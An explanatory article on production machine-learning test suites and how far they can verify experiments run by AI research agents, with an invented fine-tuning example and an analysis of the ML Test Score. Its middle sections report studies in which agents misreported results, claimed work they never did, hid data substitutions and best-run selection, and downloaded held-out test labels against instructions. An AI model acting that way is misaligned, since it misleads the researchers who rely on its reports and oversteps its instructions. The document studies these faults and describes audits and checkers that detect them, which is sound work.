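# Production machine learning tests and their use in checking research by AI agents

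## Testing machine learning in production and in a single experiment

Machine learning produces programs whose behaviour comes from data instead of from instructions written by a programmer. Companies use these programs in search engines, shops and advertising systems, where a fault may do damage for some time before anyone notices. Engineers at these companies have therefore built validation suites, which are sets of automatic checks on the data, the training code and the trained model that run before anyone relies on the results. AI systems now also run machine learning experiments and write up the findings. It is an open question how far checks made for products can show that a single experiment of this kind is reliable.

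### Training, testing and serving

Most of these production systems use supervised learning. The literature review *Using Machine Learning to Generate Test Oracles* (2021) defines a supervised learning algorithm as one that uses previously labelled training data to infer a model, which then makes predictions about new data. A typical example is predicting whether someone will click on an advertisement. Each row of the data describes one occasion when a web page showed somebody an advertisement. The features are the facts available at that moment, such as the hour, the language of the page and the product advertised. The label is whether the person clicked, which the model has to learn to predict.

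Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce a quantity called the loss. The usual loss for predicting clicks is the log-loss. If the model assigns a click probability p, the loss on that row is −ln(p) if the person clicked and −ln(1 − p) if they did not. A prediction of 0.9 therefore gives a loss of about 0.11 if the person clicked and about 2.3 if they did not. The training program computes the loss on some rows, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times.

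A model can reach a low loss by memorising its training rows and still do badly on new cases. Engineers therefore keep some labelled rows out of training and test the finished model on them. The score on this held-out test data estimates how well the model will do on new cases, provided that those cases resemble the test data and that no test rows were included in the training set.

Serving means using the trained model on live requests. When a page loads, a server computes the features for that visitor, and the model returns a probability within a fraction of a second. The pipeline is the whole chain from raw logs to the live model. It assembles the training data, computes the features, and trains, verifies and deploys the model. Since tastes and products change, many companies rerun the pipeline on a schedule, often daily, with the latest batch of logs. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023),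 who built a data validation system for such pipelines at Meta, report that engineering bugs corrupt some features in almost every batch. A person or a program then has to decide each time whether the damage is bad enough to stop the retraining.

### Why ordinary software tests fall short

An ordinary software test pairs an input with the output that a correct program must return. For example, a function that adds 20% tax to a price must turn 100 into 120, and any other result means there is a bug. Testers call the expected output, or whatever supplies it, a test oracle. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) identifies the oracle as the main difficulty in testing machine learning, because a trained model's output is learned and nobody can write down the correct value in advance.

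Labels give the right answer for every held-out row, but they don't solve this problem, because no one expects a model to get every row right. A tester would need to know the score that a faultless program would reach on this data, which is usually what the training run was meant to find out. If a model answers 71% of its test questions correctly, the code may be working properly, or a fault somewhere in it may have lowered the score from 74%.

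*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), a rubric of 28 tests drawn from Google's production systems, compares training a model to compiling a program. A compiler turns source code into a binary, the file that the machine executes. Training also produces something executable, but its source includes both the code and the training data. The data therefore need tests just as code does, and engineers need to be able to debug the trained model, monitor it and go back to an earlier version, as they would with a binary. The program can also change overnight without a programmer editing it, because a new batch of data changes the source.

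Training differs from compiling in two ways that make testing harder. A compiler rejects source code that breaks the rules of the language, while a training program accepts almost any table of numbers with the right shape and produces a model from it. And, as Breck and colleagues note, training twice on the same data often produces two different models.

A wrong result can also come from more places than a programmer is used to searching. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) lists the data, the learning program and the framework (the software library the program runs on). One partial substitute for the missing oracle is to build a second system to the same specification, give both the same inputs and look for differences in their outputs. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* calls this a pseudo-oracle and notes that it requires additional runs and that both implementations may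 contain the same mistake.

### Errors without error messages

Many faults in machine learning do not stop the program. A fault that produces a wrong result without an error message is called a silent error, or a silent bug if its cause is in the code. Shankar and Parameswaran (2021) write in *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* that such failures can occur in any component of a pipeline, and that the labels needed to expose a bad prediction often arrive late. Drawing on their work at Google, Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) report in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* that pipelines tend to keep running when the data take an unexpected form.

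Breck and colleagues describe several ways this happens. A partial outage or version upgrade in another team's system can change the meaning of a feature the model takes from it, while the feature's values still look normal. An infinite or undefined number can appear in the middle of training without raising an exception. The hardest case they mention is a bug in the code that computes a feature for both the training data and the test data. The model is then trained and tested on values with the same error, so the held-out score may look normal.

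Programs written by an AI system can run far more often than they produce the right result. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of benchmarks, cites a set of 102 data-analysis tasks from published science. On these tasks, one configuration of the Claude model wrote programs that ran in 92.2% of cases and solved the task in 32.4%. The model is from an early generation and the figures are out of date, but they show that running without errors was weak evidence at the time that a program was correct.

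### The daily pipeline and the one-off experiment

Repetition makes the production engineer's job much easier, because the engineer can compare today's data with yesterday's and the new model with last week's. Breck and colleagues recommend an automatic gate that approves or vetoes each model before it serves real users. The gate catches sudden drops by comparing the new model's predictions with the previous version's under a tight threshold, and slow decay over many versions by applying a looser threshold to the score on a validation set. An approved model can then take a small share of the traffic while the old one handles the rest. If quality falls later, an alert goes to an on-call engineer, who can restore the earlier version.

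Repetition also lets a team find out how sensitive a check should be. Shankar and colleagues point out that a check that blocks retraining too often leaves an outdated model in service, while one that blocks too seldom lets a broken model through. A team with hundreds of past batches can count how often a given threshold would have raised an alarm when nothing relevant was wrong, and adjust the threshold accordingly. A badly set threshold does some harm, but the team can correct it for the next day's batch.

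A one-off experiment, which a researcher runs once or a few times to support a claim, has almost none of what production tests rely on. It has no previous batch or earlier version of the method to compare against. Nobody has tuned a threshold for the dataset and model, and there are no customers to reveal a problem within hours. Readers may build on the resulting claim, such as "method A beats method B by 2.5 points", for years without running the code again.

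An unusual result also means different things in production and in an experiment. In production, a change from past results is a warning. If accuracy jumps by three points overnight, a sensible engineer first suspects a leak of test data. An experiment is meant to produce a change from earlier results, so the same jump is what its author hoped for. A check that flags every unusual number would therefore flag real discoveries as well as errors.

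A single experiment has some advantages over a production system. Its data stay fixed, it has no live users to protect, and anyone with the code and data can run it again. But it has few ready references, meaning trusted data, runs or numbers to compare with the thing under test. The nearest equivalents are the score published in an earlier paper and a new run of the baseline, the existing or simpler method that the new one is supposed to beat. Breck and colleagues wrote their rubric for models that retrain continuously and answer requests on a server, not for single experiments. They describe its lowest possible score, zero, as "more of a research project than a productionized system".

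### What research agents do in late 2026

A research agent is an AI system that plans and runs experiments and reports the results with little human help. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more broadly, as any system built on a language model that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. Agents that cover more of the research process propose an idea, write and run the code, analyse the output and draft the paper.

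AI agents are in daily use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks the company's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rates varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models. These are OpenAI's internal estimates about its own staff and tools. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, which could account for part of the rise.

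AI agents already produce a large volume of research outside the companies. The Russian technology site iXBT reports on a trial in which almost 1,000 agents spent twelve weeks on the preprint platform alphaXiv and produced 936 studies, with code and data attached (*Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом*, 2026). People set the general directions, supplied the computing power and fixed the budgets, while the agents formed their own hypotheses and designed their own experiments.

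Agents are weaker at original invention. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had published but the models had never encountered. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Much of what agents can do well is therefore routine research, in which they vary a known method, compare it with a baseline and report the difference. Ding and colleagues list ways such a report can mislead, including a weak baseline, a run that nobody can reproduce and a result picked afterwards from many attempts.

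### An invented experiment

The running example is an invented case in which a research agent tests a new method of fine-tuning, which means further training an existing language model on a smaller, specialised dataset. The baseline is the established fine-tuning method. The agent trains one model with each method, asks both models the same 1,000 held-out questions, and uses a script to extract the final answer from each response and compare it with the answer key.

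| | Right answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, as its original paper published it | – | 74.0% |
| Baseline, the agent's own run | 710 of 1,000 | 71.0% |
| New method, the agent's run | 735 of 1,000 | 73.5% |

The agent writes that the new method improves on the baseline by 2.5 percentage points. Both programs finished normally and the arithmetic is correct.

The fault is that the agent evaluated the baseline with a lower token limit than the new model. The evaluation script stops a model's response after a fixed number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. On 40 questions the baseline reached the limit before it finished reasoning, so the script recorded an empty answer and marked it wrong. None of the new model's answers were empty. Of the 960 questions that the baseline did answer, it got 710 right, or 74.0%, which matches the published figure.

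That division is suggestive but not conclusive, because it assumes that the baseline would have done as well on the 40 lost questions as on the others, and questions that call for long reasoning may well be harder. If the baseline had got x of the 40 right with the longer limit, its score would be (710 + x)/1,000, and the new method would still be ahead for any x below 25. At the baseline's usual rate, x would be about 30, which would put the baseline near 74.0% and the new method half a point behind it. Only a second run with equal limits can show which method is better, and until then the claim of a 2.5-point gain is unsupported.

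Faults of this type also occur in real work, on a larger scale. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), a study of how reliably researchers can label training problems by difficulty, measured the effect of the token limit on responses. The script failed to extract an answer from 9.8% of responses with a limit of 1,024 tokens, and from 3.3% with a limit of 5,120. Almost all the failures under the shorter limit were responses that had been cut off. The error was harmless for that study's question, because changing the limit altered the set of problems singled out by difficulty no more than repeating the evaluation did. The sets from the two limits had a Jaccard similarity of 0.90 (the number of problems in both sets, divided by the number in either), compared with 0.88 for two evaluations under the same limit. Whether such an error matters depends on the claim, since a limit that is too short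 for only one side of a comparison can make the other side win.

Equal token limits do not remove the problem entirely. *GlyphBench* (2026) trains language models on a collection of games and puzzles. On a separate reasoning test, the untrained base model reached a limit of about 32,000 tokens in 22.55% of its responses, compared with 6.54% for the trained model. The trained model's responses were also shorter, averaging about 7,700 tokens compared with 12,100 for the base model. In such a case, part of a measured gain may come from finishing within the limit.

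*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training language models, lists settings that change a score while the model stays the same, with generation length first. It also says to run the trained model and the baseline through the identical evaluation, and never to compare a careful measurement of one's own model with a number from somebody else's paper. The invented agent ran the baseline itself but let one setting differ. Its files contain evidence of the mistake: 40 empty strings in the baseline's output, different limits in the two configurations, and a published score three points above the agent's own.

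## What goes wrong in research produced by AI agents

An experiment can go wrong when the agent obtains data, writes and runs training code, evaluates the trained models, selects which results to keep, or writes the report. A validation suite for research agents would have to catch errors at all five stages, and the evidence of errors is in a different place for each one.

| Stage | Typical error | Where the evidence is |
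|---|---|---|
| Data | The agent trains on test rows or replaces the assigned dataset with an easier one | Data files, download logs |
| Training code | The code leaves out a step of the method or gets it wrong | Code |
| Evaluation | The agent tests two methods under different conditions, such as unequal token limits | Configuration files, raw outputs |
| Selection | The agent runs many variants and keeps the one with the best test score | Logs of all runs, including the discarded ones |
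| Reporting | The agent attaches a number to the wrong run or describes work it never did | The paper, set beside the logs and result files |

A reader who has only the finished paper sees very little of this evidence. Researchers have counted reporting errors in some detail and tested for data and selection errors in a few controlled trials, but have hardly measured errors in training code.

### Data, selection and training code

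Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four suspected pitfalls: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, reporting whichever metric made their results look best, and running many experiments but keeping the one with the best test score. Any public dataset may have been in a language model's training data, so the researchers invented a task. Each example is a sequence of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether its label is "accept" or "reject". A rule might accept a sequence only if it has exactly three triangles and its fourth shape is red.

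To detect leakage, the researchers randomly flipped the labels of 20% or 30% of the test examples. A model that has learned the rule perfectly gets every flipped example wrong, so a score obtained without leakage can't go much above 80% or 70%. One-off experiments usually have no such known limit on the correct result. In 20 runs of each system, the researchers found no case of training on test data. But The AI Scientist v2 reported test scores between 97% and 100% in four runs where it had replaced the supplied data with a subsample or with data it had created. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two runs and did not disclose them in its papers.

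The results for benchmarks and metrics were mixed. Agent Laboratory had to pick four of 20 datasets, and in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four on the list, regardless of difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 spread its choices evenly over five levels of difficulty when it was not given the best existing score on each dataset. When it was given those scores, it made 47% of its choices from the easiest level, compared with 18% without them. Neither system systematically picked the more flattering of two equally valid metrics. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which metric the instructions listed first, and The AI Scientist v2 often reported metrics it had not been asked for.

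The most serious fault was in how both systems, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, choose which of several candidate experiments to carry forward. The step that scores the candidates has access to their test results, and a test score used to choose a method no longer gives a fair estimate of how that method will do on new cases. The researchers ranked five candidates by their training and validation scores, then reversed the test scores so that the top candidate had the worst one. This should make no difference if the scoring step ignores test results. Yet The AI Scientist v2 chose the top candidate in 31.5% of trials, down from 82%, and the bottom candidate in 49%, up from zero. Agent Laboratory chose the top candidate in 43.5% of trials, down from 78.5%.

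Newer agents have the same habit. In InnovationEval, the trial in which Owen and Bye asked recent models to discover a training technique, agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) reports that the agents disclosed this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of it. Without this selection, which was outside the task's scope, little of the claimed improvement remained. Selecting the best run can produce a gain by chance alone. If the scores of identical runs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average.

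An agent with internet access can also find the test answers online. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) compared several research agents on predicting the effects of protein mutations. The paper had to exclude one agent, Kosmos, because it had retrieved the benchmark's labels and scores from the internet. An earlier run of the paper's own system, also called DiscoveryAgent, had downloaded held-out test data despite instructions to avoid it.

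There is less evidence about the training code. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Completed engineering may still contain silent bugs. Automatic checks cannot catch some of the failures that Kirgis and colleagues list, such as poor judgement about what merits publication. Instruction drift, a gradual departure from the original instructions, is easier to catch because a check can compare the final experiment with the plan.

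### Papers that do not match the work

For *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark of open research problems, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-up studies to their own papers and state what would make a follow-up trustworthy and successful. The researchers turned the scientists' conditions into lists of specific questions. Nine agents attempted all 15 studies, producing 135 submissions, each with a paper, code and logs. GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent with access to the files, judged every submission four times. A submission passed a question if at least three judgements were favourable.

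Only 21 submissions passed every question about integrity, and none met all the conditions. A single failed question fails a submission, but requiring a pass on only 90% of the integrity questions would have raised the number to just 31. The judge recorded the following faults among the 114 failures. Some submissions appear in several rows.

| Fault | Submissions | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Paper and code do not match | 90 | Training code or reporting |
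| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 | Reporting |
| False claims of completed work | 68 | Reporting |
| Use of held-out data during development | 23 | Data or selection |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 | Evaluation or reporting |
| Wrong figures for the baseline | 15 | Reporting |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 | Reporting |

Reporting errors dominate this list partly because many of the integrity questions compare the paper with the files behind it. Such a comparison can miss an error that appears in both the code and the paper.

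The agents checked their own work, but not strictly enough. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found that in 58, the agent had treated a limited check as proof of more than it tested, or had accepted a result despite evidence against it. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of models at two settings, but its launch program listed them at only one. Claude then wrote a check that all runs were complete, but took the list of expected runs from the launch program. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four of the planned runs had never started. It would have caught the omission if the list had come from the original plan.

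Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-examined the judge's answers to see whether the agents had invented results or misreported real ones. Submissions failed 52% of the questions about whether the paper matched the code and 38% of those about whether its numbers could be traced to the files, but only 1% of those about hard-coded values. In typical cases, an agent wrote that it had trained for 400 epochs (passes through the training data) when its logs showed 320, or that it had used the same training schedule for all the conditions it was comparing when the schedules differed.

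The researchers then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. After excluding 45 that were settings or extraction errors, they traced 158 of the remaining 211 reported results to the right source. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. An agent might report a standard deviation as a mean, credit the new method with the baseline's score, or present the result of one run as the average of several. The researchers found no supporting entry for the other six. After correcting for how they drew the sample, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are real values from the wrong source. The rest may not be invented, since an agent can compute a value without saving it.

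Both annotators were study authors. After the first annotator revised four labels that broke the written rules, the two agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers they both labelled. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, only 75% of the labels stayed the same, and every change was towards "wrong source". The labels may therefore understate how many numbers lack support.

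### Tracing a number to its run

Provenance is the record of which code, data and run produced a reported number. An automatic search for the number in the agent's files can't detect misattribution, because a misattributed number is in the files too. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' samples, a search of this kind accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. Their claim-to-evidence checker adds two steps to the search. It follows fixed rules and uses no language model, so it gives the same result every time on the same files.

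The checker starts by matching values. It extracts every number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent from the paper, ignores those with fewer than two significant digits, and looks in the result files for values that round to the same number. If the paper reports v with d decimal places, a file value u matches when

|u − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

A reported 0.8749 thus matches a recorded 0.87487. For percentages the checker also tries 100 × u, so that 73.5% matches 0.735.

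Next, it scores the context of each match. Let C be the set of content words around the number in the paper, or in its row label, column header and caption if it stands in a table. Let E be the set of words in the file's name and in the label attached to the recorded value. The score is

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

where the vertical bars count the words in a set. If C has 8 words, E has 6 and they share 4, there are 10 different words in all, and s = 4/(√10 × √8), or about 0.45. The checker takes the highest score among the matching entries, leaving out bulk data such as long arrays, and requires at least 0.12. One agent reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries in its files. The best-scoring entry was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify the number. The annotators had also concluded that it came from the wrong source.

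Finally, the checker tests whether the score could be a coincidence. It replaces the number with ten decoys, nearby values that lie 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units of the last decimal place above and below it. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker scores each decoy in the same context and calculates

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high) / 11

It certifies the number only if p is no more than 0.1. Since 1/11 is about 0.09 and 2/11 about 0.18, the real number has to beat all ten decoys.

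The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled results, and the annotators had traced 78 of those 85, a precision of 92%. The context score provided most of the protection against misattribution. The decoys protect against a different error, in which a wrong number happens to match an entry with a plausible label. With decoys, the checker certified 1.3% of deliberately wrong values, down from 18.9%.

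The checker's coverage is much lower, at an estimated 23% of reported results. This estimate corrects for the high proportion of certified numbers that the researchers deliberately included in their sample. The remaining results are unverified, but not necessarily false. Of the 126 labelled results that the checker did not certify, the annotators traced 80 to the right source, so treating every uncertified number as an error would be wrong more often than not. The checker misses correctly sourced numbers when a sentence reports several results at once and the shared words make up too small a part of it, when neighbouring results have almost the same labels, or when another entry scores higher than the right one.

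A language model recognized many of the traceable numbers that the checker missed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the context of each number and the three best-matching file entries. On the 129 results not used for tuning, the model and the checker both had a precision of 89%, but the model accepted 97% of the traceable numbers and the checker 54%. Because the model accepted more numbers overall, it also accepted more unsupported numbers. In the full sample, it accepted 19 of the 53, compared with 7 for the checker. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 were traceable.

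In the invented experiment, the checker could certify the scores of 71.0% and 73.5% because both trace correctly to the runs the agent names. The fault is in the baseline's token limit, which tracing alone does not examine. If the agent calculated the 2.5-point difference while writing and never saved it, the checker could leave that number unverified even though the subtraction is correct.

### Audits of the full record

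An auditor who reads the logs and code can look for faults that number tracing misses. Luo and colleagues tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect each of their four pitfalls in a set of 200 projects, half of which had the pitfall. They inserted leakage and metric misuse by hand because the agents' own work contained too few cases. The model classified 51% of the projects correctly from the paper alone, about the same as guessing, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. Accuracy improved most for leakage, from 45.5% to 80%, because the code shows how the agent split the data.

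The auditor caught 78% of the faulty projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. If 10 projects in 100 were faulty, it would flag about 8 of them along with 27 sound ones, so an auditor with this accuracy would be a poor automatic gate.

Queen and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the auditor on a narrower task. They took 50 claims from an agent's final report, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked the auditor to find the altered ones. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged claims that were altered) and recall (the share of altered claims that the auditor flagged) into a number between 0 and 1. DiscoveryAgent saves every query, its result and the current version of the code in a structured series of checkpoints. With these records the auditor scored 0.965, compared with 0.268 when it had only the report.

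How an agent organises its records also affects how well an auditor can check its work. The auditor did worse with the records of two other agents, even though those records often contained the evidence it needed. In three of six audits of Kosmos's records, the auditor missed that the researchers had changed a data coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%, because the relevant summary only pointed to the file with the true value.

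Human reviewers also benefited. In a one-hour review of a paper with inserted errors, four people with an audit agent and the full record found an average of 3.5 of the errors, while four people with only the paper and the code found 0.25. The groups were very small, and DiscoveryAgent's designers were testing their own system. The records also helped repair a real error. An audit agent identified the research round in which DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the protein test data. The researchers then restored the checkpoint from before that round and resumed the work with tighter controls on internet access.

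Altered claims are fairly easy to catch, because they are designed to contradict the record and the auditor only has to find the right entry. But if the agent ran an unfair comparison and reported its results accurately, the record and the paper agree, and the auditor has to judge whether the experiment could support the conclusion.

### How results vary with the judge and the agent

GPT-6 Astra was both the judge in *Into the Unknown* and the agent with the best results, with 11 of its 15 submissions passing the integrity audit. Lee and colleagues compared the judge with the scientists, and the two agreed on all 41 points about whether a paper had met the goal of its assigned direction. That comparison did not directly test the integrity verdicts, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the submissions again with the same questions. Opus passed 12 on integrity, while Astra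 had passed 6, and the two judges agreed on 22 of the 30. A pass rate such as 21 of 135 therefore depends heavily on the judge.

The ranking of the agents' developers was more stable. Both judges found the fewest faults in the submissions by OpenAI's agents, with Claude failing them on 1.3% of the integrity questions and Astra on 3.5%. The evidence is limited because the sample included only eight of these submissions, but it suggests that OpenAI's lead is not due only to Astra favouring its own company's models.

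Figures about particular agents also go out of date quickly. Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 ran on models from 2025 or earlier. Kirgis and colleagues mainly tested Claude Opus 4.8. In *Into the Unknown*, that model passed none of its 15 integrity audits, while the later Opus 5.5 passed four. GPT-5.6 Sol passed six, and its successor Astra passed 11.

A better audit result does not always mean that more numbers are traceable. The checker certified 63% of the numbers in Sol's papers but only 14% of those in Opus 5.5's papers, although the judge had given the two agents similar integrity scores. Only two or three of the judge's questions per submission concern whether numbers can be traced. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that Opus 5.5 gets its headline figures right but that many of its other numbers are hard to trace.

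## The ML Test Score and what it measures

The ML Test Score, a rubric that Breck and colleagues drew from Google's production systems, grades a team's testing by recording which checks the team runs on its system and how regularly. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* classes it as a measure of test adequacy, meaning how well a team has tested a system. Audits of a finished paper look for errors in the work itself, but the ML Test Score covers only the testing, so a system can score well and still contain a fault, or score zero and have none.

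The rubric has 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. Each test is an assertion about the system, such as "training is reproducible". The team should check each assertion as often as it can and fix the system if one is false. Breck and colleagues left out general software practice, such as broad unit-test coverage, because every program needs it.

### Tests from each group

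The data group begins with a schema, a written list of what each field must look like. Another test checks that every feature is beneficial. A team with k features can train k extra models, each leaving out a different feature, and compare them with the full model. If the score stays the same without a feature, that feature adds maintenance work but no predictive value. A third test, for privacy, checks that when users ask the company to delete their data, the deletion reaches the training data and any model already trained on it.

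One of the model tests checks that offline metrics, such as log-loss on stored data, move together with online metrics, such as revenue. Engineers deliberately make a model worse, serve it to a small group of users and measure how much the online metric changes. Another model test covers slices, which are subsets of the data such as the users in one country. Overall accuracy can rise by 1% while accuracy in one country falls by 50%. A team can therefore require the error in each slice to stay below a fixed limit, such as 5%, and to change by less than 1% from one release to the next.

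For infrastructure, Breck and colleagues recommend unit tests of the code that defines the model. A test that trains the model for one step on random input takes little time and exposes many mistakes in the use of software libraries. They advise against comparing a partly trained model with a stored copy from an earlier run, because such tests are hard to maintain and give little insight into why they fail. The canary test is for releasing a new model. The team first checks that the live servers can load the model, which catches models that need an operation an older server lacks. The new model then takes only a small share of the traffic.

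The monitoring tests apply to a system already in use. One compares predicted probabilities with actual outcomes. For example, if a model gives a group of advertisements a click probability of 0.9, about 90% of them should receive a click. A mismatch is a sign of a problem, although a model without one can still predict poorly. Another test checks for skew between training and serving, which occurs when the code used in training and the code used in serving compute different values for the same feature.

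### The scoring rule

A team earns half a point for a test that it runs by hand, provided that it documents and distributes the results. It earns a full point if a system runs the test automatically and repeatedly. The points in each group add up to a sum between 0 and 7, and the lowest of the four sums is the final score:

score = min(data, model, infrastructure, monitoring)

| Score | Interpretation |
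|---|---|
| 0 | "More of a research project than a productionized system" |
| Above 0, up to 1 | Some testing, but possibly serious holes in reliability |
| Above 1, up to 2 | A first pass at basic productionization |
| Above 2, up to 3 | Reasonably tested, with room for more automation |
| Above 3, up to 5 | Strong automated testing and monitoring, suitable for mission-critical systems |
| Above 5 | Exceptional automated testing and monitoring |

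Suppose a team has 4.5 points for data, 3 for its model, 5 for infrastructure and 1 for monitoring, where it runs two tests by hand. Its points total 13.5, but its score is 1, the lowest of the four. Automating two more infrastructure tests would raise that group to 7 and leave the score at 1. Automating the two monitoring tests would raise the score to 2, and adding a third automated monitoring test would raise it to 3. Monitoring would then be level with the model group, so the team would have to improve both to raise its score further.

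The descriptions of the score bands do not entirely fit the scoring rule. A team that runs all 28 tests by hand and automates none gets 3.5 in every group, which puts it in the band for strong automated testing. *What's your ML Test Score?*, an earlier version that Sculley (2016) presented at a workshop, had the same mismatch. It used the same minimum rule but gave twice the points, so a team that did everything by hand scored 7 and fell in the equivalent band.

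### Interviews with 36 Google teams

Breck and colleagues used the rubric in structured interviews with 36 teams from different parts of Google. No more than 80% of the teams used any one test, but at least half the teams had some score on most of the tests. Breck and colleagues call the test for skew between training and serving perhaps the most important and the least implemented. Skew had caused production problems for many teams but was difficult to check for.

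Few teams ran an integration test of the whole pipeline, and those that did often covered serving but not training, because training was a loose set of scripts and manual steps. Canary releases were common, mainly because release tools made them easy. One team without such tools tried a canary release once and found it too painful to repeat. The score thus depends partly on a team's tools. Breck and colleagues also scored a hypothetical system built on TFX, Google's platform for training pipelines, and found that it would count as "reasonably tested" if its owners followed the standard recommendations.

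The interviews exposed gaps in the teams' testing. One team discovered that a thousand-line file that computed its input features had no tests. Another realized that it could not detect poor predictions confined to a single country. A speech team had concluded that its system could not be biased because it processed only sound waves. When the interviewers asked how well the system handled African American Vernacular English, the team agreed that it had more to check. Several teams had relied on a larger upstream or downstream team to notice their problems, but the larger team might have different requirements or miss a small system's errors among its own.

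These examples show that a checklist can prompt experienced engineers to check things they had overlooked. The interviewers recorded which tests each team ran but not what went wrong afterwards, so the examples do not show how many faults the tests catch.

### Sorting the tests for a one-off experiment

The table below shows whether each of the 28 tests applies to an experiment like the invented one, in which a research agent compares a new fine-tuning method with a baseline. "As written" means the test needs no change, "changed" means it works after the stated change, and "no object" means a single experiment has nothing to apply it to.

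| Group | Test | Verdict | In a one-off experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A schema describes the data | As written | Covers the training and test questions |
| Data | Every feature is beneficial | Changed | Remove each part of the new method in turn and see whether the gain remains |
| Data | No feature costs too much | Changed | Weigh the method's extra computing cost against its gain |
| Data | Features follow the project's rules | As written | Includes a ban on training with test rows |
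| Data | The pipeline protects private data | As written | Matters if the data describe people |
| Data | The team can add features quickly | No object | The work ends with the result |
| Data | Feature code has tests | As written | Covers the code that prepares the questions |
| Model | Someone reviews the model code and stores it in a repository | As written | The reviewer should not be the agent that wrote it |
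| Model | Offline and online metrics correlate | Changed | Compare the script's marks with a person's marks on a sample of responses |
| Model | The team has tuned the hyperparameters (settings fixed before training) | Changed | Tune both methods equally, without using test data |
| Model | The team knows how an ageing model affects quality | No object | No model ages in service |
| Model | A simpler model is not better | As written | The baseline serves as the simpler model |
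| Model | Quality is sufficient on important slices | As written | Score each type of question separately |
| Model | The team has tested for inclusion | As written | Matters if the model treats groups of people differently |
| Infrastructure | Training is reproducible | As written | Train again with the same code and data |
| Infrastructure | Model code has unit tests | As written | Covers both methods |
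| Infrastructure | An automatic test runs the full pipeline | Changed | The pipeline ends at the results table instead of a server |
| Infrastructure | A gate checks quality before serving | Changed | The gate checks the scores before the agent reports them |
| Infrastructure | An engineer can follow one example through the model | As written | Follow one question from prompt to mark |
| Infrastructure | New models go through a canary release | No object | There is no live traffic |
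| Infrastructure | The team can roll a model back | No object | There is no earlier version in service |
| Monitoring | The team hears about changes in its dependencies | Changed | Record the versions of data, libraries and models |
| Monitoring | Training and serving inputs match the schema | Changed | Test questions take the place of serving inputs |
| Monitoring | Training and serving features agree | Changed | Both methods go through the same evaluation with the same settings |
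| Monitoring | The live model is not too old | No object | There is no live model |
| Monitoring | The model is numerically stable | As written | Watch both training runs for infinite or undefined numbers |
| Monitoring | Speed and memory use have not worsened | No object | There is no earlier version to compare |
| Monitoring | Prediction quality on live data has not fallen | No object | There are no live data |

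Twelve tests apply as written, nine need a change and seven have nothing to check. Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, a small pilot run before the main experiment somewhat resembles a canary release. Three of the seven monitoring tests have nothing to check, more than in any other group, and only the monitoring test for numerical stability applies as written.

The invented agent would score 0. It would get half a point in the model group for running a baseline and reporting the result, but no points in the other three groups. It would also score 0 if it had used equal token limits and made a fair comparison, so the score does not distinguish the faulty experiment from a sound one. The half point is for the faulty comparison itself, because the rule gives credit for running a test whether or not the team ran it properly.

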